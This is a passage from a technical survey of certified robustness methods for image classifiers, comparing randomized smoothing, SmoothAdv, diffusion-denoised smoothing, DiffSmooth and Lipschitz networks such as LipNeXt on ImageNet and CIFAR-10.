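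With this rule, the 71.1% accuracy that Carlini and colleagues certified on ImageNet at a budget of 0.5 becomes a guaranteed robust accuracy of 71.1% at 1.0, compared with 54.3% without rejection. At a budget of 2.0, the guarantee rises from 29.5% to 54.3%. The combined system is an ordinary classifier with an add-on and a detector, and the detector provably extends the guarantee.

The system has considerable drawbacks. The version for a budget of 1.0 accepts and correctly labels 71.1% of clean images, compared with 77.1% for the version without rejection. The system also has to run the full certification for every image, which took over nine minutes when Zhang and colleagues timed it. If each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong, an attacker who can resubmit an image thousands of times may eventually get a false one, so the operator would need a stricter error rate or a limit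 on repeated queries.

Certified detectors for L∞ changes show the same factor of two. Tramèr compared a certified CIFAR-10 classifier that reached 39% at 4/255 with a jointly trained classifier and detector that reached 37% at 8/255.

### Smoothing combined with adversarial training

In 2019, another team led by Salman combined smoothing with adversarial training in a method called SmoothAdv. It trains the network on adversarial examples made against the smoothed classifier, so the training attack targets the system that will run. The table gives certified accuracies compiled by Carlini and colleagues.

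| Method | Base classifier | ImageNet, 0.5 | ImageNet, 1.5 | CIFAR-10, 0.5 | CIFAR-10, 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing (Cohen and colleagues) | Trained on noisy images | 49.0% | 29.0% | 43.0% | 22.0% |
| SmoothAdv | Adversarially trained under noise | 56.0% | 37.0% | 57.6% | 38.3% |
| Denoised smoothing | Ordinary, with a trained denoiser | 33.0% | 6.0% | 41.0% | 19.0% |
| Diffusion denoiser | Ordinary, with an off-the-shelf denoiser | 71.1% | 38.1% | 63.0% | 32.1% |

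Adversarial training raised certified accuracy at every radius in the table, by up to 16.3 points on CIFAR-10. With extra training data, SmoothAdv reached 63.4% on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5 and 39.6% at radius 1.0. This was slightly better than the diffusion method at 0.5 and much better at 1.0.

This is the best evidence that smoothing and adversarial training work well together, but it does not prove that Δ is positive. A proof would require the stack's certified accuracy to exceed the accuracy of plain adversarial training under attack. In Tramèr's comparison, an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier kept 66% accuracy under attack at an L2 budget of 0.85, and it should keep at least as much at 0.5. SmoothAdv's certified accuracy is lower than that, but its true robust accuracy could be much higher than its certified accuracy, so the comparison does not settle the sign of Δ.

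SmoothAdv also differs from smoothing a finished robust model because it uses noise throughout training. An adversarially trained network from RobustBench is trained to resist changes of up to 8/255, or about 0.03, per colour value. Smoothing at σ = 0.25 typically adds changes about eight times as large, and the theorem does not guarantee that one class will still win enough of the votes to certify a useful radius.

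Zhang and colleagues tested a related combination by placing a diffusion denoiser in front of models that others had trained for smoothing, such as SmoothAdv models. Simply combining the two did not effectively improve the certificates. One likely reason is that these models had learned to classify noisy images, but the denoiser gives them clean-looking ones.

Their method, DiffSmooth, therefore puts some noise back. It denoises each noisy copy, adds several samples of weaker noise to the result, and averages the model's confidence over those samples. It then takes a vote across all the copies. The certificate still holds because all of this happens after the first noise is added. The extra classifications take little compute compared with the denoising.

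Zhang and colleagues report that DiffSmooth raised the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 39.4% to 43.6% at a radius of 1.0. On ImageNet, they report an increase from 36.0% to 53.0% at a radius of 1.5, but they also report 48.2% at a radius of 1.0. Any image certified at 1.5 is also certified at 1.0, so 53.0% and 48.2% cannot both come from the same system, and the size of the ImageNet gain is hard to judge.

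### Certificates in 2025 and 2026

Recent work on smoothing mostly tries to reduce its compute and improve its accuracy. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) addresses the mismatch between denoised images and the clean images a classifier was trained on, and notes that errors build up when denoising takes several steps. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) drops the single noise level for all images, because a single level forces a choice between accuracy at small radii and any guarantee at large ones. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) aims to speed up certification. *Beyond Classification* (2025) extends diffusion-based smoothing to other tasks that use the same pre-trained image models.

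Hu and colleagues certify robustness without sampling. Their network, LipNeXt, has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so changing an image by some distance changes its score by at most that distance. If there are two classes and the boundary between them is a score of zero, an image that scores 0.4 keeps its label under any change smaller than 0.4. The certificate is deterministic and takes one run of the network.

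Earlier Lipschitz networks did badly on large datasets. LipNeXt scales to two billion parameters and reaches a certified accuracy of 22.4% on ImageNet at an L2 radius of 1.0, up from 14.2% for an earlier Lipschitz network, with a clean accuracy of 41.0%. Carlini and colleagues' 2022 method reached a certified accuracy of 54.3% at the same radius and a clean accuracy of 77.1%, so exact and fast certificates still come with much lower accuracy on ImageNet.

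The gap is smaller on CIFAR-10. With extra synthetic training images, LipNeXt reaches 92.7% clean accuracy and certifies 68.6% at a radius of 0.28, while the diffusion method certifies 76.7% at 0.25 without fine-tuning. LipNeXt must be built and trained from scratch, so someone who already has a finished classifier would still have to use smoothing and run the classifier on thousands of noisy copies of each image.
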